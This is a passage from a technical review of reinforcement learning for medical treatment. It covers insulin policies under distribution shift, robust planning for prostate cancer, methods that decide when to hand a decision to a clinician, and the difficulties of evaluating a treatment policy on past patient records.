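The prostate policy was trained on about a million simulated patients. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) instead trained each insulin policy on a single virtual patient and then used it on nine others. They tested eight learning algorithms in three age groups and three treatment settings (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one). All eight algorithms are designed to keep harm within a set limit during training.

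The simulator builds on the UVA/Padova family of models, whose equations describe how the body absorbs and uses glucose and insulin. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) states that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts the UVA/Padova simulator for type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of glucose controllers. The simulator is therefore useful for early safety testing, but its virtual patients are simplified. *GUIDE* (2026), which studies decision support for type 1 diabetes, cautions that synthetic patients don't fully reflect how much real people's behaviour varies.

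One of the algorithms, PPO-Lag, adjusts a penalty during training until the policy meets its safety limit. On its training patients, it kept glucose in the target range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre 85.29% of the time. On unseen patients this fell to 75.20%, a loss of about two and a half hours a day. A risk index that gives extra weight to low glucose rose from 4.07 to 6.23, although the policies were supposed to keep it below 5. Six other algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points of time in range. The eighth didn't get worse, but its time in range was only 36.74% on its training patients.

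The researchers trained on one patient to represent scarce data, which is an unusually severe restriction. The test shows that meeting a safety limit on one patient is weak evidence that a policy will meet it on the next. It does not show how much training on ten or a hundred patients would help.

Kwon and colleagues then added a "shield", which predicts each candidate treatment's effect on glucose over the next two hours and makes the policy less likely to choose those that look dangerous. The predictor combines several typical glucose curves, weighted according to the patient's recent data. These weights estimate the hidden context. For type 2 patients with pumps, the shield raised PPO-Lag's time in range by 14.15 percentage points, to 92.95%. For those without pumps, the gain was 4.46 points, and glucose became more variable.

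The researchers prove that if the predictor rarely overestimates glucose by more than a set margin, any treatment the shield permits will rarely lead to low glucose within the prediction period. The working version gives less protection because it lowers the probability of dangerous treatments without ruling them out. It also turns off its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, to avoid repeated unnecessary corrections. An unannounced meal or sudden stress could make the predictions wrong.

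### Choosing which patients to plan for

An uncertainty set that is too wide makes a policy too cautious. Suppose drug A gives one type of patient 12 months and another type 2, drug B does the reverse, and drug C gives everyone 5. If one month is enough to see whether a drug works, a policy can try A and switch to B if A doesn't work, which gives either type about 11 months. But if the set allows the effects of A and B to vary independently, it includes a patient who gets only 2 months from either. Planning for that patient means giving everyone drug C, even if no such patient exists.

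Researchers can easily create this problem by choosing assumptions that simplify the calculation. Hallak and colleagues explain that worst-case planning can be solved efficiently when each transition can vary separately. But a context links the transitions, since a patient who responds to treatment A in one state will probably respond to it in others. Keeping those links makes the calculation intractable in general.

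The prostate study's uncertainty set is arguably too wide, because it lets a patient's competition parameter jump from 2 to 18 between visits, which seems biologically implausible. It is arguably also too narrow, because it excludes values well below 2, including the 0.8 at which adaptive therapy failed in the pilot's simulations. Patients with such tumours might do better on continuous treatment, but the robust policy was not trained on any such patients. The study also doesn't directly test patients whose parameters are unusual but constant throughout treatment, who are probably the most common kind of out-of-distribution patient. The nearest test is $\rho = 1$, where the adversary could choose the weakest competition every month.

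By comparison, the choice of $\rho$ made little difference. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 in training lost 0.4 months when the parameters changed at random and gained 1.7 months against the strongest adversary. Deciding which parameters can vary, and how far, may therefore deserve more effort than fine-tuning how hostile the adversary is.

A policy trained on a wider population also loses little performance if it optimizes the average outcome and can infer the context. Xie and colleagues trained another policy on a broad population, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8 and a resistant share between 0.1% and 50%. On the 32 fitted patients it averaged 48.59 months, compared with 48.43 for the policy trained on similar patients.

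They also give a theorem in which the policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks as the number of simulated training patients grows. To show that the theorem's main condition holds, they assume that a tiny change in a patient's parameters only slightly changes the probability of each set of next states. This assumption fails for their prostate model, which is deterministic, so even a tiny change can move all the probability to a different state. The evidence that the policy works on new patients therefore comes from the simulations, in which every patient follows the same two equations. Simulating more of these patients would not prepare the policy for a third type of cancer cell, or for a tumour that spreads during a break in treatment.

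## Handing decisions to a clinician before harm occurs

Simulation cannot prepare a policy for every patient, so a hospital also needs a rule for when a clinician should take over. Researchers call learning such a rule from data *learning to defer*. Most methods evaluate each decision separately by its immediate result, which works for reading an X-ray but not for choosing a treatment with delayed side effects.

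### One decision at a time

In the basic version, the system chooses whether a model or a human expert answers each question. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) defines the system's loss on a case as the loss of whichever one answers. If all wrong answers are equally bad, the best rule is to defer to the human whenever the human is more likely to be right than the model's most probable answer. For example, if the model gives its most probable diagnosis a 70% chance of being correct and doctors are right in 80% of such cases, a doctor should decide.

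Many versions add a fee for the expert's time. In Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, which deals with forecasting, the cost of using expert $k$ is

$$C_k(x, y) = \big(h_k(x) - y\big)^2 + \beta_k,$$

where $h_k(x)$ is the expert's forecast for case $x$, $y$ is the true value and $\beta_k$ is the fee. The model's own forecast is free.

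*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) applies the idea to antibiotics. It adds "defer" to the list of possible actions and gives it the reward

$$r(\text{defer}) = r(a) + \lambda_{\text{defer}},$$

where $a$ is the antibiotic the doctor chose. The bonus $\lambda_{\text{defer}}$ is positive, so raising it sends more patients to the doctor. When the policy deferred more than 40% of cases, its lead over the doctors widened on the cases it kept, because it had learned to keep those in which doctors chose worst. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses a similar bonus to make a treatment rule abstain where it is uncertain.

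Doctors can usually tell within days if an antibiotic isn't working, so the immediate result is a fair measure of the choice, apart from any resistance the drug causes. Treatments for chronic illness are harder to judge by their immediate results.

### When the immediate result looks fine

To illustrate the problem, Joshi and colleagues describe a policy that recommends continuing a patient's pills when a clinician would switch to injections. Suppose the patient has HIV, and each visit scores 1 if the virus is under control and −5 if treatment has failed (the numbers here are invented). The virus is under control today, so both treatments score 1 for this visit. The probability that treatment will have failed by the next visit is 40% with the pills and 10% with injections.

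A rule that compares immediate results finds a tie. If the clinician's time costs anything at all, the patient stays on the pills. Over two visits, however, the expected totals are

$$1 + 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-5) = -0.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 1.4,$$

so switching is better by 1.8. If treatment fails, the same rule will probably defer at the next visit, because the clinician's choice will then have the better immediate result. By that time the patient has already lost 6 points, and resistance may have ruled out some drugs permanently.

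### Handing over now or one visit later

Joshi and colleagues designed Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD) for a hospital that receives a finished target policy $\pi$ from elsewhere and may not be allowed to retrain it. The hospital has records of its own patients, whom its clinicians treated under a behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$. SLTD leaves $\pi$ unchanged and uses these records to learn in which states, and at which visits, a clinician should decide instead.

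The method first fits a separate patient model for each visit number $t$, each with a posterior distribution (a Dirichlet for discrete states). It then draws $K$ sequences of models from these posteriors, with one model per visit in each sequence. The experiments used $K = 200$.

Within each sampled sequence $M$, the calculation starts at the last visit and works backwards:

$$Q^M_t(s,a) = r^M_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T^M_t(s' \mid s,a)\, V^M_{t+1}(s').$$

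Here $V^M_{t+1}$ is the value of all later visits, at each of which either the policy or a clinician decides, according to the deferral rule already calculated for that visit. Averaging $Q$ over the treatments that each would choose today gives two values:

$$V^M_{\text{wait}} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^M_t(s,a), \qquad V^M_{\text{now}} = \sum_a \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, Q^M_t(s,a).$$

Both include the same deferral rule for later visits, so the difference between them is the effect of delaying the handover by one visit. The system defers if

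$$P_M\big(V^M_{\text{wait}} < V^M_{\text{now}} - c\big) > \tau,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a deferral and $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. SLTD estimates the probability on the left as the share of sampled sequences in which waiting loses more than $c$. It starts with a rule that never defers and repeats the backward pass on resampled versions of the records to refine the result.

The system avoids unnecessary calls to a clinician by comparing deferring now with deferring one visit later. Suppose that, under the rule, a clinician should take over at the next visit. If the expected loss from one more visit under the policy is only 0.2, then at $c = 0.5$ the system waits. If a resistant virus could emerge during that visit and the expected loss is 3, the system defers today, even though today's blood test is normal. Joshi and colleagues call such a policy pre-emptive.

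The published equations simplify the problem by applying $c$ to today's deferral but not to later ones, which affects the number of calls. If calling a clinician today would make three later calls unnecessary, the rule does not count the clinician time saved.

### What the cost and the threshold do

Suppose SLTD samples 100 sequences of models for a patient, and waiting loses more than $c = 0.5$ in 70 of them. With $\tau = 0.5$, the system defers. If the hospital is short of staff and sets $c = 2$, the count may fall to 30, and the system does not defer. At $\tau = 0.2$, the system would defer in both cases. Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller $c$ in critical care than in chronic care, and want experts who know the risks to set it.

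The count reflects only how unsure the hospital is about which model is right, because each sampled model already averages over chance in the patient's course. A count of 70 therefore does not mean that waiting would harm 70% of patients. With enough records, all the sampled models give the same answer and the count approaches 0 or 100, however variable the illness is.

The count also leaves out the size of the loss. Suppose waiting loses 20 points in 10 of the 100 models and gains half a point in the other 90. The average loss is $0.1 \times 20 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.55$, about three times the cost of 0.5, but the system defers only if $\tau$ is below 0.1. A hospital worried about rare, severe harm would need a very low threshold, or a rule based on the average loss or on the worst models.

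A related weakness affects out-of-distribution patients. Suppose no patient in the records received either the policy's treatment or the clinicians' in this state at this visit. If the prior treats all treatments alike, waiting looks worse in about half of the sampled models. Any positive cost pushes the count below 50, so at $\tau = 0.5$ the policy keeps control of a patient on whom the hospital has no relevant data. Lowering $\tau$ helps, and the hospital could also defer to a clinician whenever a patient is too unlike those in the records.

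Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study that second approach in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their learner starts with no data and asks a mentor what to do whenever the current state is unlike those it has seen. They motivate this with an example in which one of two untried actions leads to permanently high rewards and the other to permanently low rewards. Without help, a learner can find out which is which only by trying one and risking the permanent loss.

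They prove that the learner's average shortfall from the mentor and how often it asks questions both tend to zero. The proof assumes that experience in one state carries over to similar states. The mentor's own performance may also be far from the best possible.

The guarantee is weak for a detailed patient state. The bound on the total shortfall grows with the number of decisions $N$ as $N^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the dimension of the state space. With 13 measurements, halving the bound on the average shortfall would again take about 268 million times as many decisions. The result shows that safe learning with a mentor is possible in principle, but a hospital could not rely on the bound.

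### Four experiments

Joshi and colleagues tested SLTD in four settings. The first is a synthetic illness with eight states, two treatments and 15 steps. The reward is −5 in state 6 and 1 in every other state. In states 2, 3 and 4, the target policy tends to choose the treatment that makes state 6 more likely. Between steps 5 and 12, the better treatment becomes the worse one, but the policy also switches, so it still tends to choose the worse treatment. A good deferral rule should hand the decision to the clinician in states 2, 3 and 4, while the reward is still 1.

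The second is a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 13 glucose levels and 25 insulin treatment options. A decision is due every 15 minutes for 24 hours. During the day, the parameters of one virtual adolescent gradually change into those of another. The target policy was learned from patients whose parameters stayed constant. The "clinician" is a second learned policy that Joshi and colleagues trained on the changing patients and made somewhat random.

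The other two use HIV records from EuResist, a database of more than 65,000 people treated between 1983 and 2018. Joshi and colleagues used data from 32,960 patients, averaging 14 years each in steps of four to six months, and considered the 25 most common drug combinations. HIV mutates under pressure from the drugs, and a virus that resists one drug may also resist others in its class. Continuing a failing combination can therefore reduce the patient's later options, which makes resistance a delayed side effect.

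In the first HIV case, the target policy gives a first-line treatment, and deferring means switching to the second-line treatment in medical guidelines. In the second case, the target policy gives a first-line treatment usually used for HIV subtype C, and deferring means giving a different first-line treatment, which clinicians chose for patients with another strain.

The table gives the average total reward and, in brackets, the share of steps at which the system deferred. The four experiments use different reward scales, so rewards can only be compared within a column. Madras and colleagues' method is an ordinary learning-to-defer method that Joshi and colleagues adapted to use the same target policy.

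| Method | Synthetic | Diabetes | HIV, case 1 | HIV, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLTD | 8.03 (51%) | 36.93 (40%) | 14.79 (34%) | 8.75 (46%) |
| SLTD, dynamics assumed stationary | 5.59 (100%) | 34.33 (100%) | 11.02 (63%) | 4.29 (32%) |
| SLTD, immediate reward only | 5.58 (100%) | 36.82 (41%) | 9.67 (53%) | 4.59 (34%) |
| SLTD, one sampled model | 8.01 (51%) | 36.68 (30%) | 9.31 (52%) | 6.49 (37%) |
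| Madras and colleagues | 5.73 (100%) | 35.39 (33%) | 3.33 (40%) | 4.97 (36%) |
| Target policy alone | −1.80 | 13.20 | 5.84 | 3.29 |
| Clinician policy alone | 5.49 | 34.24 | 14.12 | 5.63 |

In the synthetic illness, the version that assumes stationary dynamics and the version that uses only immediate rewards both did best when they deferred at every step, which reproduces the clinician policy. With the penalty for deferring set to zero, the immediate-reward version's estimated deferral probabilities were high only in state 6, after the harm had occurred, while SLTD's were also high in states 2, 3 and 4.

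Planning ahead made little difference in the diabetes simulator, where the immediate-reward version scored 36.82 and SLTD scored 36.93. Insulin acts within hours, so the immediate result predicts later outcomes well. Allowing for change over time mattered more, since the stationary version, which assumes no such change, again did best by always deferring to the clinician.

In the HIV cases, both planning ahead and allowing for change seem to matter. The system deferred to the clinician more often around the time the virus escaped control or became resistant. In the second case, where the virus evolves faster, it deferred earlier and for longer.

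Joshi and colleagues also tried a version that hands the patient over permanently. In the synthetic illness, it deferred only in state 6 and scored 3.04. In the diabetes simulator, it never deferred and scored 13.27, about the same as the target policy alone. This version does not use the information in the records about how clinicians treat patients, so it can't estimate what a handover would gain.

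### How a mixture can beat the clinicians

SLTD scored higher than the clinician policy in all four experiments, although it used the clinicians for about half of the decisions or fewer. This is possible because the clinicians are not better in every state. Suppose the policy scores 1.0 at 60% of visits and −1.0 at the rest, while clinicians score 0.8 at every visit, and today's treatment doesn't affect what kind of visit comes next. The policy alone averages 0.2 and the clinicians 0.8. Using the policy at the first kind of visit and clinicians at the second gives

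$$0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.92.$$

The same holds when treatments do affect later visits, provided that the patient model is correct and deferral carries no penalty. The proof works backwards from the last visit, where choosing the better of the clinician and the target policy gives at least the clinicians' value. Suppose the mixture is at least as good as the clinicians in every state from visit $t+1$ onwards. Then letting a clinician decide at visit $t$ and using the mixture afterwards is at least as good as using clinicians throughout, and the mixture takes this option or a better one. Repeating this step back to the first visit shows that the mixture is at least as good as the clinicians, and the same argument shows that it is at least as good as the target policy.

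When the model is inaccurate, switching between a policy and clinicians can be worse than following either alone. In the first HIV case, the method of Madras and colleagues scored 3.33, below both the target policy (5.84) and the clinicians (14.12). Changing treatment at the wrong moments, or changing back too early, can evidently do more damage than following either plan consistently, so a hospital can't assume that adding deferral to a policy makes it safer.

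SLTD's lead over the clinicians is also uncertain in that case. SLTD scored 14.79 ± 0.27 and the clinicians scored 14.12 ± 0.59, so the ranges overlap. SLTD's more credible advantage is that it did about as well as the clinicians while deferring to them at only a third of the steps. In the second case, it scored 56% more than the clinician policy, a difference far outside the margins of error.

### How reliable the HIV estimates are

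Joshi and colleagues tested SLTD's recommendations in simulation, not by treating patients. The true dynamics are available for the synthetic illness and the diabetes simulator, so they ran each method in those. For HIV, they had to fit another model to the records by maximum likelihood and use it to simulate patients. They acknowledge that errors in this model could bias the comparison. The margins of error reflect only variation between simulated runs, not errors in the model.

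The experiments also simulated the clinicians. In both HIV cases, the "clinician" follows a fixed treatment plan, so the experiments test when to switch from one plan to another. Joshi and colleagues also assume that after every deferral the patient gets the treatment the clinician policy prescribes. Real clinicians may respond differently, particularly if the system calls them only for difficult patients.

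The tuning favours SLTD. Joshi and colleagues tried 66 combinations of settings for it (11 values of $c$ and 6 of $\tau$) and reported the one with the highest value, while the method of Madras and colleagues had only 11 settings. Choosing the best of 66 could not by itself produce the gap between 14.79 and 3.33, but it could easily produce SLTD's lead of 0.11 over the immediate-reward version in the diabetes simulator.

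The table allows a rough check on how much small differences in score mean, because a method that always defers should score the same as the clinician policy. In the synthetic illness, two such versions scored 5.58 and 5.59, while the clinicians scored 5.49. The gap of about 0.1 is larger than the sum of the reported margins of error, 0.05 and 0.04.

The researchers chose settings by value before subtracting any cost, so the chosen $c$ is also a poor measure of what a clinician's time is worth. For the synthetic illness, the best setting was $c = 0.01$ for SLTD and $c = 5$ for the version with one sampled model, yet the two deferred equally often and scored almost the same. A hospital would need to set $c$ from its own staffing and then check how often the system defers.

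### Too few patients at each step

A separate model for each step needs a lot of data. The diabetes simulator has $13 \times 25 = 325$ combinations of state and treatment, and 96 steps in a day, so the method has to learn 31,200 combinations of state, treatment and step. Joshi and colleagues describe sampling ten patient trajectories. If these were the whole training set, they would provide 960 transitions, and most of the predictions would come from the prior.

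The HIV dataset is much larger but still sparse. If its 32,960 patients were spread evenly over 100 states and 25 drug combinations, each pairing of state and drug combination would have about 13 patients at each step. In fact, common pairings have many more and rare ones have none, and fewer patients remain at the later steps, where delayed harm appears.

In these records a step is a period of each patient's own treatment, so the model for the fifth step can pool patients who reached it in 1990 with others who reached it in 2015, when very different drugs were available. SLTD accounts for changes during one patient's treatment, but not for changes in the virus or in medical practice over the decades.

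Like any model indexed only by time, the model for step 20 needs mutations or past treatment in its state to link resistance to the drugs a patient took at step 5. The paper's appendix lists mutations as part of the HIV state, but the main text mentions only cell counts and viral loads.

With so little data for each combination, we would expect epistemic uncertainty to be high, but Joshi and colleagues found that its share was about 1% in the synthetic illness and the diabetes simulator. Each figure comes from one simulated patient, at the first deferral. The calculation also holds the parameters $\theta_t$ fixed at one estimate and samples models around it, so it leaves out uncertainty about $\theta_t$ itself, and the true epistemic share may well be higher.

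When the system defers to a clinician, Joshi and colleagues want it to show how much of its uncertainty is epistemic. If that share is high, the clinician might consult colleagues or consider an experimental treatment. Underestimating it would hide the cases in which a second opinion is most useful.

With a single sampled model, value fell in both HIV cases, by 26% in the second. In the first, the system did worse even though it deferred more often, at 52% of steps instead of 34%.

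### Information missing from the chart

Clinicians know things that aren't recorded in the chart, which is a good reason to defer to them, but hidden confounding can cause SLTD not to defer.

Suppose half of the patients have a trait that clinicians can see but that isn't recorded in the chart. Drug X cures 80% of patients with the trait and 40% of those without it, and drug Y cures 50% of both groups. Clinicians give X to patients with the trait and Y to the others, which cures 65% overall. The target policy gives everyone X, which would cure 60%, so the system should defer to the clinicians. But X cured 80% of the patients who received it in the clinicians' records, so a model fitted to those records predicts that the policy will cure 80%, and the system never defers.

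*Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) treats the clinician's intended treatment as information about the patient. In the example, an intention to give X shows that the patient has the trait, so an algorithm that is told the intention can also cure 65%. The intention is useful even if clinicians are consistently wrong. If they gave Y to patients with the trait and X to the rest, they would cure 45%, and an algorithm that gave the opposite treatment would cure 65%.

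In one proposal, a patient starts under a clinician's care, and the algorithm takes over when that becomes beneficial. At each visit, the algorithm considers the patient's history and all the clinician's intentions so far. The first time its choice differs from the clinician's, it takes over for the rest of the treatment. It can still use the clinician's earlier intentions but is designed to need no new ones, because clinicians have little reason to think carefully about an intention that an algorithm will override. The best time to take over varies between patients, and the method finds it using a version of the Bellman equations.

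Always following the clinician and always following the ordinary algorithm are both special cases of this approach, so the best rule of this kind is at least as good as either, provided the hospital can identify it. Records alone are enough to identify it only under explicit assumptions. A randomised trial that also records what clinicians would have done is a safer source.

Laurendeau and colleagues illustrate the problem with a trial in which 630 patients with chronic back pain were randomised to the drug duloxetine or enhanced self-care, and three months later to exercise with manual therapy or a psychological therapy. The trial data can be used to find the best treatment rule based on the chart, but they don't include the physicians' recommendations. Laurendeau and colleagues therefore add a hypothetical set of 1,000 patients whom physicians treated as they saw fit. The example shows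 what data a hospital would need, but not how much patients would gain.

The two methods also protect against different failures. Initiation regimes keep the clinician in charge until there is a reason to switch to the learned policy, which makes them the more cautious way to start at a new hospital. After the switch, the basic version never returns the patient to the clinician. SLTD can defer to the clinician at any visit, including when a patient's condition becomes unusual in the second year.

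Handing over the whole decision may discard useful information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) considers a model that uses vital signs and an expert who uses only the patient's spoken history. Even the best deferral rule relies on just one of these sources for each patient, so a model that also receives the expert's finding can do better. The loss from deferring is probably smaller in a hospital, because a clinician who takes over can read the vital signs too.

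### When the clinician is tired, busy or unlikely to respond

SLTD assumes that a clinician is always available, performs equally well whenever called and costs the same each time. Much recent work on deferral drops one of these assumptions.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, 2026) allows the expert's reliability to change, for example through fatigue. Its deferral rule uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers to predict how reliable the next answer will be. The rule adapted better than earlier methods in tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech. A hospital could use this rule only if it learned quickly whether each decision was right, and a harm that appears in month 20 would come too late to correct the rule.

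*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which is about language models with human reviewers, replaces the constant penalty for deferring with one that depends on the queue. Suppose a clinician can handle 6 deferred cases an hour and a ward's system defers 8. After four hours, 8 patients are waiting, and the next one will wait about 80 minutes. A deferral meant to prevent harm may then reach the clinician after the harm has occurred. SLTD's equations omit this delay because they assume the clinician's treatment starts at once.

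Switching back and forth is also disruptive. In the diabetes simulator, SLTD deferred at 40% of 96 steps, or about 38 times a day for one patient. Its rule penalizes 38 deferrals in a row the same as 38 separate interruptions. In a study of coding agents, *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) penalize each switch and also decide when the human should return control.

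A deferral rule can change how well the expert decides. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary deferral methods send experts a skewed mix of cases. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images, but methods set to defer about 10% of all images deferred between 38% and 48% of that class.

The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies each. Participants who received mostly one type of galaxy were less accurate on that type than participants who received a balanced mix, possibly because they expected a more even split and doubted their own judgement. This experiment did not involve doctors or medical decisions, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that clinicians will treat a selected group of patients as well as the records suggest.

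Clinicians may also intervene without being asked, or ignore a request. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) estimates how likely a human is to override the machine and adjusts its rule for switching control to match. The test task was keeping a small drone at the right height.

Few of these newer methods deal with delayed harm to a patient. Montreuil and colleagues cite SLTD as closely related to their work, but point out that in their setting, consulting an expert changes which forecasts the system sees and does not change the outcome. A treatment decision changes the patient, so a hospital would need a method that plans for this while allowing for queues and tired staff.

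Predicting clinicians' behaviour more accurately would not correct their mistakes. Joshi and colleagues warn that deferring to a biased expert can lead to biased decisions. If clinicians undertreat pain in one group of patients and the reward counts only survival, the records will show no loss from deferring to them. As a precaution, the system may then hand those patients over to the clinicians who undertreat them.

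## Checking a policy on past data

A hospital can estimate how its patients would have done under a learned policy or a deferral rule before using it, based on records of patients whom clinicians treated using their own judgment. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. An analyst can reweight the recorded patients, simulate the policy in a patient model, or combine the two. Each approach usually produces a single average, which can look good because of a dozen unusual records or an error in the model.

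### Reweighting recorded patients

Clinicians sometimes happen to give the treatments that the target policy would have given. Importance sampling gives those patients extra weight, to make up for similar patients whom clinicians treated differently. For patient $i$, with total reward $G_i$, the weight and the policy's estimated value are

$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_\beta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i .$$

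This estimate is right on average if the clinicians' probabilities $\pi_\beta$ are correct, the records cover the policy's treatments, and nothing unrecorded influenced both treatment and outcome. Even when these conditions hold, a single estimate can be far off.

Suppose the policy always recommends the same dose, and clinicians choose that dose 80% of the time, independently at each decision. The share of patients whose treatment matches the policy for 20 decisions is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. In a dataset of 1,000 patients, about 12 would match, each with a weight of 87, and the other 988 would have a weight of zero. If 2 of the 12 died, the policy's estimated mortality would be 17%, which looks better than, say, 20% under the clinicians. One more death would raise the estimate to 25%. The 95% confidence interval for 2 deaths in 12 runs from about 2% to 48%.

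The effective sample size measures this loss of information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ if all the weights are the same. If nine patients have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 41, it is only 1.5. In the dosing example it is 12, and the hospital would need about 43,000 patients to raise it to 500.

A clinician who agrees with the policy once will probably agree again, so real decisions are not independent, and more patients may follow the policy throughout than this calculation gives. But the policies that differ most from clinicians' decisions are still the hardest to check this way. At 90% agreement, 12% of patients would follow the policy for 20 decisions, but at 55%, roughly the agreement of Yan and colleagues' best-scoring sepsis policy, about 6 in a million would.

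The basic formula can also give impossible results. If 15 patients followed the policy instead of 12, and all survived, the estimated survival rate would be 130%. Weighted importance sampling prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $n$. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) describes this version as biased but consistent, meaning the bias disappears as the data grow. With little data, the bias can be severe. For example, if only one patient followed the policy, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

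An analyst can use more of the records by weighting each reward only for the treatments given up to that point. After 5 decisions, 33% of patients still match the policy, so the estimate of early rewards is fairly stable. By decision 20, the estimate for later rewards again depends on about 1% of patients. Delayed side effects are therefore estimated from the fewest patients.

Small errors in the estimated probabilities of clinicians' choices also multiply. If the analyst estimates that clinicians chose the policy's dose 70% of the time for one group of patients, but the true figure is 80%, those patients' weights are 14 times too large after 20 decisions.

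### Simulating the policy and correcting the simulation

Evaluating a policy with a patient model requires no weights. The analyst starts a simulation from each test patient's first recorded state, lets the policy choose the treatments, and averages the simulated rewards. Every patient contributes, so the estimate varies little from one sample to the next, but it includes all the model's errors.

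Fitted Q-evaluation has a similar strength and weakness. It works like fitted Q iteration, except that each round adds the value of the treatment the target policy would choose next, instead of the highest value available. It therefore estimates the value of a given policy without searching for a better one. Rhee's stroke policy showed a gain under this method, but the gain disappeared once the reward no longer included baseline severity.

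The result is in units of reward, so researchers often translate it into mortality. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) estimated each patient's expected return, sorted the patients into 20 groups by that estimate, and compared the groups' survival rates. This relationship describes patients treated by their clinicians. If an evaluation overestimates a new policy's value, using such a curve to estimate mortality makes the policy's death rate look lower.

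Doubly robust estimators start from the model's prediction and use reweighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate for one patient is

$$\hat V(s) + \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}\,\big(r - \hat R(s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat R$ is the predicted reward and $\hat V$ is its average over the treatments the policy would choose. Suppose the policy would give everyone drug B, and the model predicts that 70% would recover. Clinicians gave B to 200 of 1,000 similar patients, and 120 of them recovered instead of the predicted 140. Each of the 200 has a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$, so the correction is

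$$\frac{5 \times (120 - 140)}{1000} = -0.10,$$

and the estimate falls from 70 to 60%.

With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the probabilities are right. For a sequence of decisions, the analyst applies the correction at every step, working backwards:

$$\hat V^{\text{DR}}_t = \hat V(s_t) + \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big(r_t + \gamma\,\hat V^{\text{DR}}_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

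The ratios still multiply from step to step, so the correction for a harm at decision 20 again comes from the 1% of patients who match. Hidden confounding makes both the model and the probabilities wrong, so the method fails.

### Why a policy needs a different model for its test

Suppose researchers compare 50 policies that all have a true value of 5, and their patient model's errors in estimating those values have a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring policy will score about 6.1. Simulating a million new patients in the same model will give 6.1 again, with a tiny margin of error, because the new patients follow the same wrong equations. In a second model whose errors are independent of the first's, the policy would score 5 on average.

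The second model should therefore be fitted to data from different patients, and preferably have a different design. For example, a neural network could be used to train the policy and a mechanistic model to test it, or the reverse. Two models fitted to records with the same hidden confounding will still share its bias, so their agreement can give false confidence.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) contains the most debated evaluation of this kind. The researchers assigned each patient to one of 750 states every four hours and defined the possible treatments as 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. They built a model by counting the transitions between states, then calculated the best policy for that model using a reward based on survival.

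They reported that the policy's estimated value was reliably higher than the clinicians'. They also reported that mortality in a second, independent set of patients was lowest among those whose actual doses matched the policy's. *Position* (2024), a critique of the field, notes that they used weighted importance sampling, while later sepsis studies used doubly robust variants. Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

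The critics focused on how few patients supported the estimate and on what the policy recommended. In their guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues warned that a large dataset can have a small effective sample size for the policy under test. Three days of four-hour windows contain 18 decisions, so the arithmetic above applies almost unchanged. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) examined the doses the policy recommended for individual patients and questioned whether they made clinical sense.

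Comparing mortality by how closely clinicians' doses matched the policy's can also make a harmful policy look good. In the earlier example with hidden shock, untreated patients died less often only because they were less ill. A policy of never giving the drug would match their care, so mortality would be lowest among patients whose treatment agreed with the policy, even though withholding the drug from everyone would cause more deaths.

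Members of the original team later tested the policy for specific dangers in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They defined four hazardous situations and compared the policy with clinicians on past records. The policy made fewer hazardous decisions in three of them, with no significant difference in the fourth. This check is useful because it doesn't require estimating survival, but it covers only the hazards that someone thought to define. Researchers have since found that most sepsis studies pair treatments with the wrong state, which is another reason to distrust reported gains in this field, whichever estimator a study used.

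### Do the estimators work?

Yu and Huang proposed a new estimator and tested it on the records of 14,012 patients with sepsis. This test can show whether the estimates are stable, but not whether they are accurate, because nobody knows the true value of a policy that clinicians never used. To check accuracy, researchers need a simulator in which they can run the policy and compare the result with the estimate.

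In 2024, Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick built *EpiCare*, a simulator of illnesses that last many visits. Each simulated disease has hidden states with overlapping symptoms, 16 treatments, and adverse events when symptoms become extreme. They generated eight diseases and simulated a randomised trial of 131,072 patients for each. They trained policies on the trial data and predicted the policies' performance with four forms of importance sampling and a direct, model-based method. Then they ran each policy on 1,000 new simulated patients.

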